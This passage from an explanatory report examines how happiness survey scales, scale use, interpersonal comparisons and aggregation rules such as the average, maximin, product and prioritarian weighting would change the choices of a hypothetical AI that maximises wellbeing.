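A higher μ raises this number and a higher σ lowers it. The spread matters more as c grows, because c is squared in the σ term. The ranking flips when c is about 1.75. When c is 2, group A's mean is −0.74 and group B's is −0.76, so group A is now happier.

The same method works whenever the two standard deviations differ. In large samples they are almost never exactly equal, so there is nearly always a relabelling that reverses the ranking.

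Bond and Lang's 2018 empirical supplement applies this to nine well-known research topics. In its ranking of 59 countries, Nigeria comes fifth if happiness follows a bell curve, first if happiness is skewed to the right about as strongly as American wealth, and last if it is equally skewed to the left. An AI looking for the least happy country could therefore pick Nigeria or rule it out, depending on which distribution it assumes.

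### Kaiser and Vendrik's reply

Kaiser and Vendrik (2020) argue in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?* that most of these reversals are impossible or implausible. Their test compares the share of people in each group who score at or below each point on the scale. If one group has the smaller share at every point, no relabelling of the answers can make that group less happy on average.

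Policies X and Y fail this test. Under X, one of the four people scores 3 or less, and under Y nobody does. But three people score 8 or less under X, and all four do under Y. A relabelling that stretches the bottom of the scale therefore favours Y, and one that stretches the top favours X.

Groups A and B pass the test, since group B has fewer people in the bottom category and fewer in the bottom two combined. Bond and Lang reverse the ranking only by assuming differences within the categories. The reversal requires some of group B's "not too happy" people to be much unhappier than the survey allowed anyone to report. The bell curve includes such people because its tails have no limit. Kaiser and Vendrik call such reversals "highly speculative".

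Bond and Lang could reply that treating everyone who gives the same answer as equally happy is also an assumption. But Kaiser and Lepinteur compared ordinary answers about life satisfaction with answers on a continuous scale, where people can report small differences, and found nearly identical results. This suggests that differences between people who give the same answer matter little on longer scales. They could matter more when there are only three answers to choose from.

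Kaiser and Vendrik also ask what the relabelled scales would mean. Replacing each answer h on a scale from 0 to 10 with e^h makes the step from 0 to 1 worth 1.72 and the step from 9 to 10 worth 13,923, over 8,000 times as much. Probably nobody answers a survey this way. Experiments in the 1980s by Bernard van Praag and colleagues suggest that people prefer even steps. When participants matched ages to labels from "young" to "old", they divided adult life into equal stretches of about 15 years.

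The two sides also disagree about what happiness is. Kaiser and Vendrik assume that it comes in amounts, which surveys record imperfectly. Bond and Lang say their argument would hold even for a perfect survey if happiness itself can only be ranked. No experiment on survey scales can settle this. But most people would agree that the difference between a broken leg and a stubbed toe is bigger than the difference between a stubbed toe and an itch, so differences between feelings seem to have at least rough sizes.

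### How evenly people space the numbers

Kaiser and Lepinteur turned the dispute into something they could measure. They look at the gaps between neighbouring numbers on a person's scale and define the cost of non-linearity as

C = (standard deviation of the gaps) / (largest standard deviation possible)

The cost is 0 when all the gaps are equal and 1 when the whole range of happiness lies between two neighbouring numbers. It doesn't depend on where the wide gaps are, so stretching the bottom of the scale has the same cost as stretching the top.

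In April 2026, 1,127 people in the UK and the US rated their life satisfaction from 0 to 10 and then showed how they had understood the scale. They moved sliders for the numbers along a line until the distances between them matched what they had meant. The sliders started in random positions so that the layout wouldn't suggest an answer.

The average departure from equal gaps was between 0.15 and 0.20, depending on how the researchers handled careless answers. Their preferred estimate is 0.174. About 36% of people said they had meant the gaps to be equal. Roughly another third had departures below 0.2, and very few had departures above 0.5.

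Other methods mostly gave lower figures. For example, the researchers asked people to rate their own height from 0 to 10 and compared the ratings with their height in centimetres, which gave a cost of about 0.14. Doing the same with weight gave 0.17 in one survey and 0.24 in another.

Kaiser and Lepinteur describe this as mild non-linearity. But sliders left in their random positions would have an average cost of only about 0.3, so 0.17 is not especially close to even spacing. Some of the non-linearity may be clumsiness with an unfamiliar task.

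The logarithmic scale that made the AI switch to policy Y has a cost of about 0.25 when answers run from 1 to 10. That is slightly outside the range of averages, though well within what some individuals reported. But the AI's choice can change with much less bending. A scale with a cost of only 0.07 makes the two policies tie. Its nine gaps have widths in the ratio 3, 3, 4, 3, 3, 3, 3, 2, 2, so Dev's step is worth 4 and Ana's two steps are worth 2 each. Bending the scale slightly further in the same direction makes Y better, while bending it in the opposite direction increases X's advantage.

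### Testing the published research

To see how much this matters in practice, Kaiser and Lepinteur built a database called WellBase. They searched the top 30 economics journals for studies of life satisfaction and similar measures published between 2010 and May 2025. They found 97 suitable papers and reproduced the 73 whose data they could obtain. These contain 28,522 estimates of how factors such as marriage or income relate to wellbeing. For each estimate, they looked for the most even scale that would change its sign, turning an apparent benefit into a harm or the reverse.

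About 25% of the estimates change sign on some plausible scale. If the answers give only an order, so any spacing between them is acceptable, the figure rises to about 60%. These are worst cases, because the researchers could choose a different scale for each estimate, and people can't be using all those scales at once.

The important findings are more robust than these figures suggest, because most of the estimates are for background variables that the papers never reported. Among the estimates that the papers discussed and that were statistically significant at the 5% level, plausible scales almost never reversed the sign. However, about 85% of the results that were only just significant, with p-values between 0.01 and 0.05, lost significance on some plausible scale.

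Happiness scales also compare well with other survey scales that economists use. Changing the numbers assigned to survey answers, while keeping the answers in the same order, could reverse 41% of the wellbeing estimates in the five leading economics journals, compared with 58% of those for trust and 56% of those for attitudes to risk.

### Why an optimizer needs the sizes

A researcher who wants to know whether unemployment makes people unhappy only needs the sign of the effect. An optimizer has to compare actions, so it also needs the size of each effect relative to the others. Kaiser and Lepinteur found these relative sizes much less stable than the signs.

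Researchers compared the harm of unemployment with the benefit of multiplying household income by about 2.7 (raising its natural logarithm by one). Across the studies that measured both, the average harm of unemployment was two to five times that benefit on plausible scales. If any scale that keeps the order of the answers is allowed, the harm could be one to ten times the benefit.

Suppose an AI can either keep one person in work or multiply each of three people's incomes by 2.7. If keeping the job matters twice as much as one person's income gain, the AI should raise the incomes, but if it matters five times as much, the AI should save the job. Both actions help on every plausible scale, so knowing that they help isn't enough to choose between them. A small change in the ratio could move the AI's whole budget from one programme to the other.

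Even with a very large sample, estimates can vary widely depending on how the scale's numbers are spaced. Kaiser and Lepinteur used data on 1.2 million Americans to estimate how much extra income would make up for being unemployed. For someone on the median income of $54,000, the estimate was about $226,000 a year with evenly spaced numbers, and between $186,000 and $312,000 on scales with a cost of 0.2. The WELLBY's price has the same weakness because it depends partly on an estimate of how much income raises life satisfaction.

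Bond and Lang found a similar problem in the trade-off between unemployment and inflation. If happiness follows a bell curve, a one-point rise in a country's unemployment rate does 1.7 times as much harm as a one-point rise in inflation. With a slight skew to the right, the two are equally harmful, and with a stronger skew, unemployment appears to do good.

### The Easterlin paradox

People may also change how they use the scale over time. In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin observed that richer people report being happier than poorer people in the same country, but average reported happiness doesn't seem to rise as a country gets richer. Other economists dispute how widely this pattern, known as the Easterlin paradox, holds, but it seems to hold in the United States. An AI that relied on the raw scores would count decades of American economic growth as having done nothing for happiness,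 even if the scores stayed flat only because people had changed how they used the scale.

Easterlin's explanation was hedonic adaptation, often called the hedonic treadmill. People's aspirations rise with their incomes, so they end up feeling no better than before. The rival explanation is rescaling, which changes only people's reporting function. They do feel better, but they grade their lives more strictly. The best possible life in 2008 included things that nobody could have had in 1959, so the top of the Cantril ladder now stands for a better life.

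Prati and Senik worked out what the history of happiness would look like if rescaling were the whole explanation. They write a person's reported satisfaction as

reported score = (h − k) / d

Here h is the person's true satisfaction, measured on the scale as people used it in the starting year. The number k is how far the bottom of the scale has moved since then, and d is how much the scale has stretched. Suppose someone's true satisfaction stays at 8. If the scale stretches by a tenth, they report 7.3. If the whole scale instead moves up by two points, they report 6.

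To detect such changes, Prati and Senik use surveys in which people also rated how their lives had been five years earlier. In 1959, Americans rated their lives 6.58 on average. In 1964, they rated their current lives 6.81 but their lives in 1959 only 5.92. If they remembered 1959 correctly, they were now grading it on a stricter scale.

Some of the gap could be due to faulty memory. To check, Prati and Senik interviewed about 1,600 Americans twice, two weeks apart, and found that people remembered their earlier satisfaction as 0.12 points lower than they had reported at the time. Adding 0.12 to 5.92 gives 6.04, so satisfaction rose by 0.77 points between 1959 and 1964 on the 1964 scale, compared with only 0.23 in the raw averages.

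Repeating this up to 2008 gives a very different trend. If the scale only stretched, average satisfaction in 2008 was 17.2 on the 1959 scale, about two and a half times its starting level. If the scale only moved up, satisfaction roughly doubled. Over the same period, income per person nearly tripled.

### War and the pandemic

The correction can also lower the scores. Ukrainians reported the same average life satisfaction in 2023, during the Russian invasion, as in 2018. But when Gallup asked them in 2023 to rate their lives five years earlier, they rated the past well above the present. After correction, their average satisfaction fell by about two points between 2018 and 2023.

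The first year of the COVID-19 pandemic followed a similar pattern. By raw scores, 2020 was one of the happiest years on record in France, and German scores also rose. But in 2022, Germans rated 2020 as clearly worse than the years before it. The corrected scores fall in both countries, which fits separate evidence that major depression and anxiety disorders rose by about 25% worldwide during the pandemic.

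### Adaptation or rescaling

Both explanations predict the same raw scores. Easterlin thought people rate the past low because they judge what they had then, such as a lower income, by their present standards instead of recalling how they felt. If so, the 5.92 shows only that Americans in 1964 wouldn't have wanted to return to their 1959 incomes.

Ukraine is the hardest case to explain by adaptation alone. Lower expectations would have had to leave Ukrainians feeling as satisfied in the second year of a full-scale invasion as they did in 2018. They probably adapted somewhat, but it is hard to believe that this cancelled out the entire effect of the war.

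Prati and Senik offer other evidence for rescaling. In a panel of 990 people in the UK, life events explained 10 to 11% of the changes in corrected satisfaction, but only about 3% of the changes in raw scores. People rated their past satisfaction in the same survey in which they listed the year's events, which weakens this evidence, because someone who had just reported a new job might have concluded that they had been less happy before. In the US survey, 42% said their idea of the best possible life had risen over five years, 38% said it hadn't changed and 20% said it had fallen.

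Prati and Senik call both extremes implausible and don't claim that American happiness really doubled. They expect the truth to lie in between, with people both adapting and rescaling somewhat.

If adaptation explains most of the flat trend, raising everyone's income is largely wasted effort, and an AI should look for improvements that people don't get used to. If rescaling explains most of it, higher incomes do make people happier, but an AI that relied on raw scores would stop trying to raise incomes because the average score wasn't rising. Such an AI might also misjudge the effect of having children. In the German data, the birth of a child was associated with a fall of 0.15 points in raw life satisfaction, but a rise of 0.05 to 0.20 points after correcting for rescaling, though the lower figure could be due to chance.

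Better surveys would help. Prati and Senik recommend asking people every year how satisfied they are now and how satisfied they were a year ago. They also recommend asking at least once how satisfied people were two weeks ago, to estimate memory errors. An AI could easily collect these answers, but it would still have to assume whether the scale had moved or stretched, because the answers about the past give it only one equation for two unknowns, k and d.

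## Comparing one person's happiness with another's

Suppose everyone spaced the numbers on a happiness scale evenly and never changed how they used them. An AI could then compare Ana's gains with each other, and Dev's with each other. To average their scores, it would also have to know whether one of Ana's points represents as much happiness as one of Dev's. This requires an interpersonal comparison, a judgment that one person's level, gain or loss of wellbeing is larger than another's.

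### Robbins's objection

Everyone compares other people's happiness. A father with two children and one window seat, for example, gives it to the child who would be more upset without it. But the British economist Lionel Robbins argued in 1932 that no observation could show such a judgment to be right, because people can look only into their own minds. *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?* (List, 2002) quotes his conclusion: "There is no way of comparing the satisfactions of two different people."

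We can't tell from people's choices whether one person feels more satisfaction than another. If Ana gets 2 units of satisfaction from a walk and 5 from a film, she picks the film. If she felt everything a thousand times more strongly, she would get 2,000 and 5,000, and she would still pick the film. Her choices between gambles would stay the same too. William Stanley Jevons argued in the nineteenth century that nobody could ever discover such a difference between two minds.

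Robbins was willing to treat people as equally capable of satisfaction, but he thought this was an ethical assumption that economics couldn't establish. In a 1938 comment, *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, he told the story of a Brahmin who rejected Bentham's arithmetic because he claimed to be ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins had no sympathy for the Brahmin, but he knew of no way to prove him wrong. He called the practical implications of his dispute with other economists "very slender", since he and the others mostly made the same egalitarian assumption. The implications are larger for an AI that maximizes an average, because someone has to specify the assumption as a number.

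Murray Rothbard objected in *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics* (1956) that even the ethical assumption makes no sense, because without a unit of satisfaction nobody can say what it would mean for two people's satisfactions to be equal. Any answer to Robbins therefore has to supply a unit.

### Levels, differences and zero points

Someone who compares Ana with Dev could be comparing any of these:

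- Levels: Ana is happier than Dev.
- Differences: a carer would help Dev twice as much as a pay rise would help Ana.
- Zero points: Ana's life is above the neutral level, at which a life is neither good nor bad for the person living it, and Dev's is below it.

We can compare differences without comparing levels. If two rooms had thermometers with degrees of the same size but different, unknown zeros, you could tell which room had warmed up more, but not which was warmer.

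To maximize the average happiness of a fixed group of people, an AI only needs to be able to compare changes in their happiness. If we add 5 to every score Dev could report, the total rises by 5 whatever the AI does, so the best action stays the same. If we double all his possible scores, his gains and losses count twice as much, and the best action may change. The AI can therefore maximize the average without knowing whether Dev is happier than Ana, as long as it knows how many of her points equal one of his. But as Plant (2020) points out in *A Happy Possibility About Happiness (And Other Subjective) Scales*, to say that the English are happier than the Americans, we also need to be able to compare levels of happiness.

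Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, list the rules an AI could use with each kind of information. They require a rule to rank the options whatever people's scores are, and to rank any two options using only the scores for those two. The rule must also prefer an option that is better for everybody, and give everybody equal influence.

| What the AI can compare | Name | Rules available |
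|---|---|---|
| The order of each person's own states | Ordinal, non-comparable | None |
| The differences between each person's own states | Cardinal, non-comparable | None |
| Levels across people | Ordinal, level-comparable | Maximize the lowest score, or the highest |
| Differences across people | Cardinal, unit-comparable | Maximize the sum |
| Levels and differences across people | Cardinal, fully comparable | Maximize the sum, the lowest score or the highest |
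| Levels, differences and ratios across people, from a shared zero | Ratio-scale comparable | All of these, and others such as maximizing the product |

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that there is no acceptable rule for combining people's happiness if we know only how each person's states rank from worst to best. Amartya Sen later showed that knowing how far apart those states are for each person doesn't help if we can't compare one person with another. So even if survey scores measured those distances perfectly, an AI that couldn't compare people would still have no acceptable way to combine their scores.

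List adds that a shared zero avoids Arrow's result even without comparable levels or differences. For example, an AI could count how many people each option leaves above the neutral level, though it would need another way to break ties.

### A choice that depends on the exchange rate

Ana, Ben and Chloe share a house and have to move together, either to the city or to the country. Each of them rates how happy they would be in each place.

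| | City | Country |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 0 |
| Ben | 4 | 6 |
| Chloe | 4 | 6 |
| Total | 18 | 12 |

An AI that adds these scores chooses the city. It could instead rescale each person's answers before adding them, so that their worst option scores 0 and their best scores 1.

| | City | Country |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 1 |
| Chloe | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 1 | 2 |

The AI now chooses the country. Each person's preferences are the same in both tables, but the exchange rate between Ana's points and the others' is different. In the first table, Ana's gain from the city is five times Ben's gain from the country. In the second, the two gains are equal. The AI chooses the country whenever one of Ana's original points is worth less than 0.4 of one of Ben's or Chloe's.

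### Range and variance normalization

The rescaling in the second table is range normalization. It assumes that the gap between the best and worst options is equally large for everybody, which makes strong feelings count for less and mild feelings count for more. Suppose Ana has a migraine, Ben has an itch, and a single dose of medicine could treat either of them. It would raise Ana's happiness from 2 to 8 or Ben's from 7 to 7.5. After range normalization, each gain is worth 1, so the AI has no reason to prefer treating the migraine.

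Range normalization has advantages as a way of sharing power, because it gives everyone the same influence and nobody can get more by exaggerating all their feelings. This makes it more like a voting system than a measurement of happiness.

The results also depend on which options are available. Suppose the three friends could also move to the coast, which Ana rates 5 and Ben and Chloe rate 0. Ben's and Chloe's ratings of 4 for the city now become 0.67, because the coast has replaced the city as their worst option. The totals are now 2.33 for the city, 2 for the country and 0.5 for the coast. Adding an option that is nobody's favourite has changed the AI's choice from the country to the city.

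Variance normalization divides each person's scores by the standard deviation of those scores across all the options, as MacAskill and colleagues do for accounts of wellbeing. It assumes that people's feelings vary by the same amount overall, even if the gap between best and worst options is larger for one person than for another. Suppose there are ten houses to choose from. Ben hates one of them and likes the other nine equally, while Chloe likes five and dislikes five. Range normalization makes the gap between a good house and a bad one worth 1 for both. Variance normalization makes it worth 3.3 for Ben and 2 for Chloe, so Ben's one strong objection counts for more than any of hers. Like range normalization, this method removes any difference in how strongly two people feel overall, and its results depend on which options are available.

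Designers could avoid the dependence on the options by fixing the same two reference points for everyone. List suggests deprivation and having all one could want. If we assume that moving from the first to the second benefits everyone equally, we can compare all other gains with it. The Cantril ladder comes close, because its top step is "the best possible life for you". But the best possible life for someone with a severe lifelong illness may be much worse than other people's. If they take "for you" literally, each step on their ladder could be a smaller gain than a step on someone else's.

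### Shifters and stretchers

Survey answers about happiness don't reveal how people use the scale, because nobody knows what the right answers are. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, got around this with calibration questions, which should have the same answer for everyone. Some were visual, such as how dark a circle is or how curvy a line is. Others described a situation, such as having a good or bad memory, and asked people to rate it as if it were their own. If Ana rates a circle's darkness at 80 and Ben rates it at 60, they are probably using the scale differently.

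The researchers surveyed Americans on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, and kept 3,358 people who passed quality checks. Each answered 18 calibration questions on a scale from 0 to 100. When the researchers plotted different groups' answers against each other, the points fell close to straight lines, so two numbers can describe how a person uses the scale. The shifter measures how high their answers are in general, and the stretcher measures how widely they spread them out. Leaving out random error,

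answer = 60 + shifter + stretcher × (common score − 60)

The common score is the average rating people would give if they all rated the same thing. The shifters had a standard deviation of about 8 points, and 95% of the stretchers were between 0.4 and 1.6. If something has a common score of 70, a person with an ordinary shifter of 8 and stretcher of 1.3 rates it 81, while a person with an equally ordinary shifter of −8 and stretcher of 0.7 rates it 59.

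The shifter changes a person's score by the same amount whatever the AI does, so it doesn't affect which action maximizes the average for a fixed group. The stretcher does affect this, because for the same improvement, someone with a stretcher of 1.6 reports four times the gain of someone with a stretcher of 0.4. An AI that relied on raw scores would therefore favour people who use more of the scale. Asking again later wouldn't solve this, because about 89% of the variation in stretchers persisted when many of the same people answered the calibration questions a second time, typically seven weeks later.

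If Ana's stretcher were 1.6 and Ben's and Chloe's were each 0.4, Ana's gain from the city would shrink from 10 points to 6.25. Ben's and Chloe's gains from the country would each grow from 2 points to 5, so the country would win by 10 to 6.25. Three housemates would rarely differ this much, and the city still wins if all their stretchers are close to 1.

### What the adjustment changes

Benjamin and colleagues tested their method on height and weight, where they could compare people's ratings with physical measurements. Adjusting for how people used the rating scale raised the strength of the relationship between ratings and measurements from 0.49 to 0.85 for height and from 0.40 to 0.91 for weight, where 1 is a perfect match.

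The adjustment made little difference to how life satisfaction relates to factors such as income, marriage and unemployment, but it changed some of the results for anxiety more. Different groups use the scale similarly near 70, the average for life satisfaction, and less similarly near 55, the average for freedom from anxiety. Happiness also varied less than half as much between people in the adjusted figures as in the raw answers, although about four-fifths of this reduction comes from removing random error, not from correcting for scale use.

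The method also works better for groups than for individuals. To correct Ana's score, the researchers would have to divide by an estimate of her stretcher. If her true stretcher is small, a slight error in the estimate can produce an absurd result, so the researchers estimate averages and other group statistics instead. These are enough for most research, but an AI choosing between Ana and Ben needs to correct each of their scores. It could reduce the error by asking far more than 18 questions, if people were willing to answer them.

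The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, published two evaluations of the study, summarized in *Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Well-Being* (2025). The reviewers, Caspar Kaiser and Alberto Prati, whose own studies of happiness scales this report has discussed, were both very positive. Kaiser thought the most important finding was that scale use had little effect on the results for life satisfaction, which would make measures like the WELLBY more viable. But he wanted to see whether this holds in other countries and in more traditional surveys, and how the method compares with existing corrections for scale use. Prati doubted the method would work as well with the two or three calibration questions a large survey could realistically include. The researchers are preparing a revised version with data from the Understanding America Study, a large representative survey.

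Kaiser also identified a trade-off between the two kinds of calibration question. People probably see the same circle in much the same way, but they may not rate circles the way they rate their lives. Questions about imagined situations are closer to real life, but people may fill in missing details from their own circumstances.

Neither kind shows how strongly people feel. Suppose Ana feels every joy and pain twice as intensely as Ben, but both use 100 for their own best state and 0 for their own worst. They could still rate every circle identically, and the adjustment would then treat a point of Ana's happiness as equal to a point of Ben's. Benjamin and colleagues accept that a common scale is necessary but not sufficient for comparing groups' wellbeing.

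### Whether people already share a scale

Plant gives a reason to expect people to use happiness scales in roughly the same way. People who answer a survey want to be understood, but the questions are vague and they can't discuss with other respondents what the numbers mean, so they have to guess how everyone else will use the scale. The economist Thomas Schelling studied a similar problem by asking students where and when they would meet a stranger in New York if they couldn't communicate. The most common answer was noon at Grand Central Station. Plant suggests that happiness scales have an obvious shared interpretation too, in which the ends are the highest and lowest levels of happiness that occur in practice and the steps between them are equal.

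If this is right, people already use a common unit, which would help explain why so few refuse to answer happiness questions. People skip these questions about as often as questions about their education or marital status.

The calibration study fits the hypothesis poorly for individuals, because their stretchers should all be close to 1 if everyone had settled on the same scale. Plant could reply that the darkness of a circle has no familiar highest and lowest levels, so people have less to coordinate on. The hypothesis is more plausible for averages over large groups. Age, income, education and the other characteristics that Benjamin and colleagues measured explained only 7% of the variation in shifters and 14% in stretchers, so most of the differences between people would cancel out in a large group's average. But they might not cancel out in comparisons between countries, because people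 in different cultures may have different ideas of what a 7 means.

### Inference from shared biology

People have similar nervous systems, and most react to burns, hunger and bereavement in similar ways. John Harsanyi argued that when two people have similar preferences and reactions, we should assume they get the same satisfaction from similar situations. He called the assumption of a hidden difference between them "a completely gratuitous hypothesis".

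List compares this to translation, drawing on the philosopher W. V. Quine. When someone else says "rabbit", nothing they do can completely rule out that they mean "undetached rabbit part". We assume they mean what we mean because that is simpler, and conversation works well on that basis. A sceptic can reply that a lack of evidence for a difference isn't evidence of equality. But in every other subject we accept simple explanations over needlessly complicated ones, and the sceptic needs a reason to make an exception for feelings.

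The argument from similarity is much weaker when people visibly differ. We can easily conclude that a burn hurts less for someone born unable to feel pain, but it is harder to say how much it hurts someone who is only somewhat less sensitive than average, or someone who complains a lot. Similarity is a reason to give similar people similar scores, but it doesn't establish how to compare the scores of people who differ.

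In 1881 Francis Edgeworth proposed a unit that might allow comparisons between people's happiness, the smallest change in pleasure that a person can notice. If Ana can distinguish 100 levels between misery and bliss, and Ben only 50, her range by this measure is twice his. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng, who defends interpersonal comparisons in *A Case for Happiness, Cardinalism, and Interpersonal Comparability* (1997), has used the same unit. But comparing people this way assumes that a barely noticeable change is the same amount of happiness for everybody. Ana may just be better at telling similar feelings apart, as a wine taster is with flavours.

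### Extended preferences

Harsanyi also proposed that we compare people by imagining being them. An ordinary preference is between two situations for yourself, while an extended preference is between being one person and being another, with each person's tastes as well as their circumstances. For example, you might prefer being Ben in the country to being Ana in the country.

Gambles can turn these preferences into numbers. Suppose an observer, Eva, gives 0 to being Ana in the country and 1 to being Ana in the city. If she is indifferent between being Ben in the city and having an even chance of being Ana in either place, then Ben's life in the city scores 0.5. If his life in the country scores 0.7 by the same method, he gains 0.2 from living in the country. If Chloe's scores are the same as Ben's, the two of them gain a total of 0.4 from the country, while Ana gains 1 from the city, so the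 AI should choose the city.

Another observer might put Ben's and Chloe's lives at 0.2 in the city and 0.9 in the country. Together they would then gain 1.4 from living in the country, so the AI should choose it. Harsanyi thought fully informed observers would agree. Whatever makes the observers' preferences differ, such as their genes and upbringing, can be included in the description of each life, so that they all compare the same things.

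The philosopher John Broome argued that describing the causes of people's preferences doesn't stop those causes from affecting the observer's own preferences. Someone brought up to value learning may still prefer a scholar's life to an athlete's, even when the description of each life includes the upbringing that led to it. An observer also has to know how good another person's life feels to that person before she can decide whether she would rather be them. Extended preferences, which are preferences about being one person or another, help people state interpersonal comparisons precisely, but people still have to make those comparisons.

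### Partial comparability

Sen argued in 1970 that we often don't need an exact exchange rate between one person's happiness and another's. His example was Nero playing his fiddle while Rome burned. If we refuse to compare people at all, we can't say that the fire reduced the Romans' total wellbeing, because Nero might have enjoyed it enough to outweigh everyone else's suffering. A rough comparison is enough to say that it did, because the total falls at any remotely plausible exchange rate between Nero's pleasure and another Roman's pain.

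Sen's method is to choose a range of plausible exchange rates between people's points, and to rank one option above another only if it does better at every rate in the range. Suppose one of Ana's points is worth between half and twice as much as one of Ben's or Chloe's. Her 10-point gain from the city is then worth at least 5 of their points. Ben and Chloe would gain only 4 points together from the country, so the city ranks higher. If her points might be worth only a quarter of theirs, her gain could be worth as little as 2.5, and the AI can't rank the two options. Stretchers ranging from 0.4 to 1.6 leave the choice open in this way.

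This is the most defensible of these answers because it assumes the least. It also works better for large populations than for three housemates. When a policy affects millions of people, individual differences in scale use mostly cancel out, so the AI can use a much narrower range. They don't cancel out if the people who gain use the scale differently from the people who lose. This might happen with a policy that helps the young at the expense of the old, since Benjamin and colleagues found that scale use varies with age.

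Someone still has to set the range, and the AI needs a rule for when it can't rank the options. It could leave things as they are, ask the people affected or let them vote.

### What a perfect brain measurement would settle

Suppose a scanner could measure everything in the brain that affects how a person feels. It could show whether Ana was exaggerating her dislike of the country. It might also show whether moving there would upset her more than losing her job did. Designers wouldn't have to worry about shifters or stretchers, because the AI wouldn't rely on anyone's answers.

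List considers ideal evidence of this kind and finds that it still isn't enough to compare people. If Ana and Ben both have a reading of 50, they could be equally happy, but the readings are just as consistent with Ana being ten times happier because her brain produces ten times as much happiness for each unit on the scanner. To rule this out, we have to assume that the same reading means the same amount of happiness in everyone. The scanner can't test this assumption, because it measures brains, not feelings. Even with this assumption, if readings only rise and fall with happiness, they show who is happier but not by how much. To calculate an average, the AI also needs readings that show how large each change in happiness is.

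The assumption is reasonable, and it is true if feelings depend on the brain in the same way in everybody. People who doubt that they do can still accept the assumption because it is the simplest explanation. List also separates whether we can find out how two people's happiness compares from whether there is a fact to find. If there is a fact, an AI with the wrong exchange rate is mistaken about people's happiness. If there isn't, designers are choosing a convention and have to defend it on other grounds, such as fairness.

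The scanner also wouldn't settle how much weight to give each person. Suppose it showed that Ana feels everything twice as intensely as Ben, and that both have the same illness. An AI maximizing average happiness would give the only dose of medicine to Ana, because it counts every unit of happiness equally. Someone who thinks every person has an equal claim might prefer to toss a coin. If the assumption about its readings holds, the scanner could test the Brahmin's claim to be ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. But even if he were right, someone would still have to decide whether his happiness should count for ten times as much.

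## The rule that combines many people's wellbeing

Suppose designers have settled how to compare people, so that a point represents the same amount of wellbeing whoever has it. They still need a rule for combining everyone's points. Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev have scores of 8, 7, 6 and 3, and the AI can leave things as they are or bring about one of three other outcomes:

| Outcome | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Dev | Average | Lowest score | Product | Sum of square roots |
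|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 8 | 7 | 6 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 1,008 | 9.66 |
| P | 10 | 9 | 8 | 1 | 7 | 1 | 720 | 9.99 |
| Q | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5.75 | 5 | 1,080 | 9.58 |
| R | 8 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 6.5 | 4 | 1,536 | 10.11 |

An AI that maximizes the average score picks P, and one that maximizes the lowest score picks Q. An AI that maximizes the product of the scores, or the sum of their square roots, picks R. All of them have the same information about the four people, so better measurement wouldn't lead them to the same choice.

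### The average and the lowest score

Moving from the present scores to P gives Ana, Ben and Chloe 2 points each and takes 2 points from Dev. Defenders of the average can argue that blocking this would deny three people a benefit to spare one person a loss of the same size. The main objection is that the average doesn't depend on who loses, and Dev was already the least happy of the four. Sen (1999), in *The Possibility of Social Choice*, considers this indifference to distribution an important limitation of the utilitarian approach that began with Bentham.

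Q is the better option under maximin, the rule that makes the worst-off person as well off as possible. John Rawls defended a version of it in 1971 by asking what principles people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they would turn out to be. He thought they would protect themselves against ending up in the worst position. In Q nobody scores below 5, while anyone who chooses P might turn out to be Dev, who scores 1. But Rawls applied his principle to income and other all-purpose resources, not to happiness.

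Harsanyi replied that no sensible person makes decisions this way. Someone offered a dull job in New York and a much better one in Chicago would have to stay in New York, because the flight to Chicago might crash. Maximin also ignores how much everyone else loses. It ranks Q above an outcome in which Dev has 4.9 and the other three have 10 each. Even in a large population, the worst-off person's score would determine the AI's choice, and if the AI couldn't help that person, it would have no reason to help anyone else. A variant called leximin fixes this last problem by comparing the second-lowest scores when the lowest scores tie.

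### The product and prioritarianism

The product of everyone's scores is often called Nash welfare, after the mathematician John Nash, who used a product in 1950 to work out fair bargains. It counts equal percentage gains equally, so raising Dev from 3 to 4 counts as much as raising Chloe from 6 to 8. It also avoids much of the difficulty of comparing different people's scores. If Dev used numbers twice as large for everything, every product in the table would double, and the AI would still choose R.

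But the product depends on where the scale starts. If researchers numbered the same scale from 11 to 20 instead of 1 to 10, the product would be 75,240 for P and 72,576 for R, and the AI would switch to P. An AI that maximizes the average would choose P on either scale. A true zero is also a problem, because one person at 0 makes the product 0, however well or badly everyone else is doing.

Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more the worse off the person who receives it. An AI can apply this view by transforming each score with a function that flattens out as scores rise, such as the square root, and adding the results. With the square root, going from 1 to 4 counts as much as going from 4 to 9. The view explains what is wrong with P without treating equality as valuable in itself. Unlike a prioritarian, someone who values equality for its own sake has to see something good in lowering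 Ana to Dev's level, even if Dev gains nothing.

The difficulty is deciding how much priority to give. With square roots, R beats P only narrowly, and a slightly straighter curve would reverse the result. Berdoz and Wattenhofer build their AI's objective from a formula that makes this choice explicit:

W = ((h₁^q + h₂^q + … + hₙ^q) / n)^(1/q)

When q is 1, W is the average. As q falls towards 0, the formula approaches a rule that ranks outcomes by the product of people's wellbeing, and as q falls without limit, it approaches maximin. For the outcomes in the table, P ranks highest if q is above about 0.6, R if q is between about 0.6 and −2.2, and Q if q is lower still. Designers can't work out which q to use from the happiness data.

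### Arrow's theorem

After Robbins's attack on comparisons between people, many economists tried to do without them. They were left with each person's own ranking of the options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) sets out five conditions that Kenneth Arrow wanted a rule for combining rankings to meet:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule works whatever rankings people have.
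- Social ordering: it ranks the options from best to worst, perhaps with ties but never in a circle.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone prefers one option to another, so does the rule.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: how it ranks two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no single person whose preferences always prevail.

Arrow proved that when there are at least three options and at least two people, no rule meets all five conditions.

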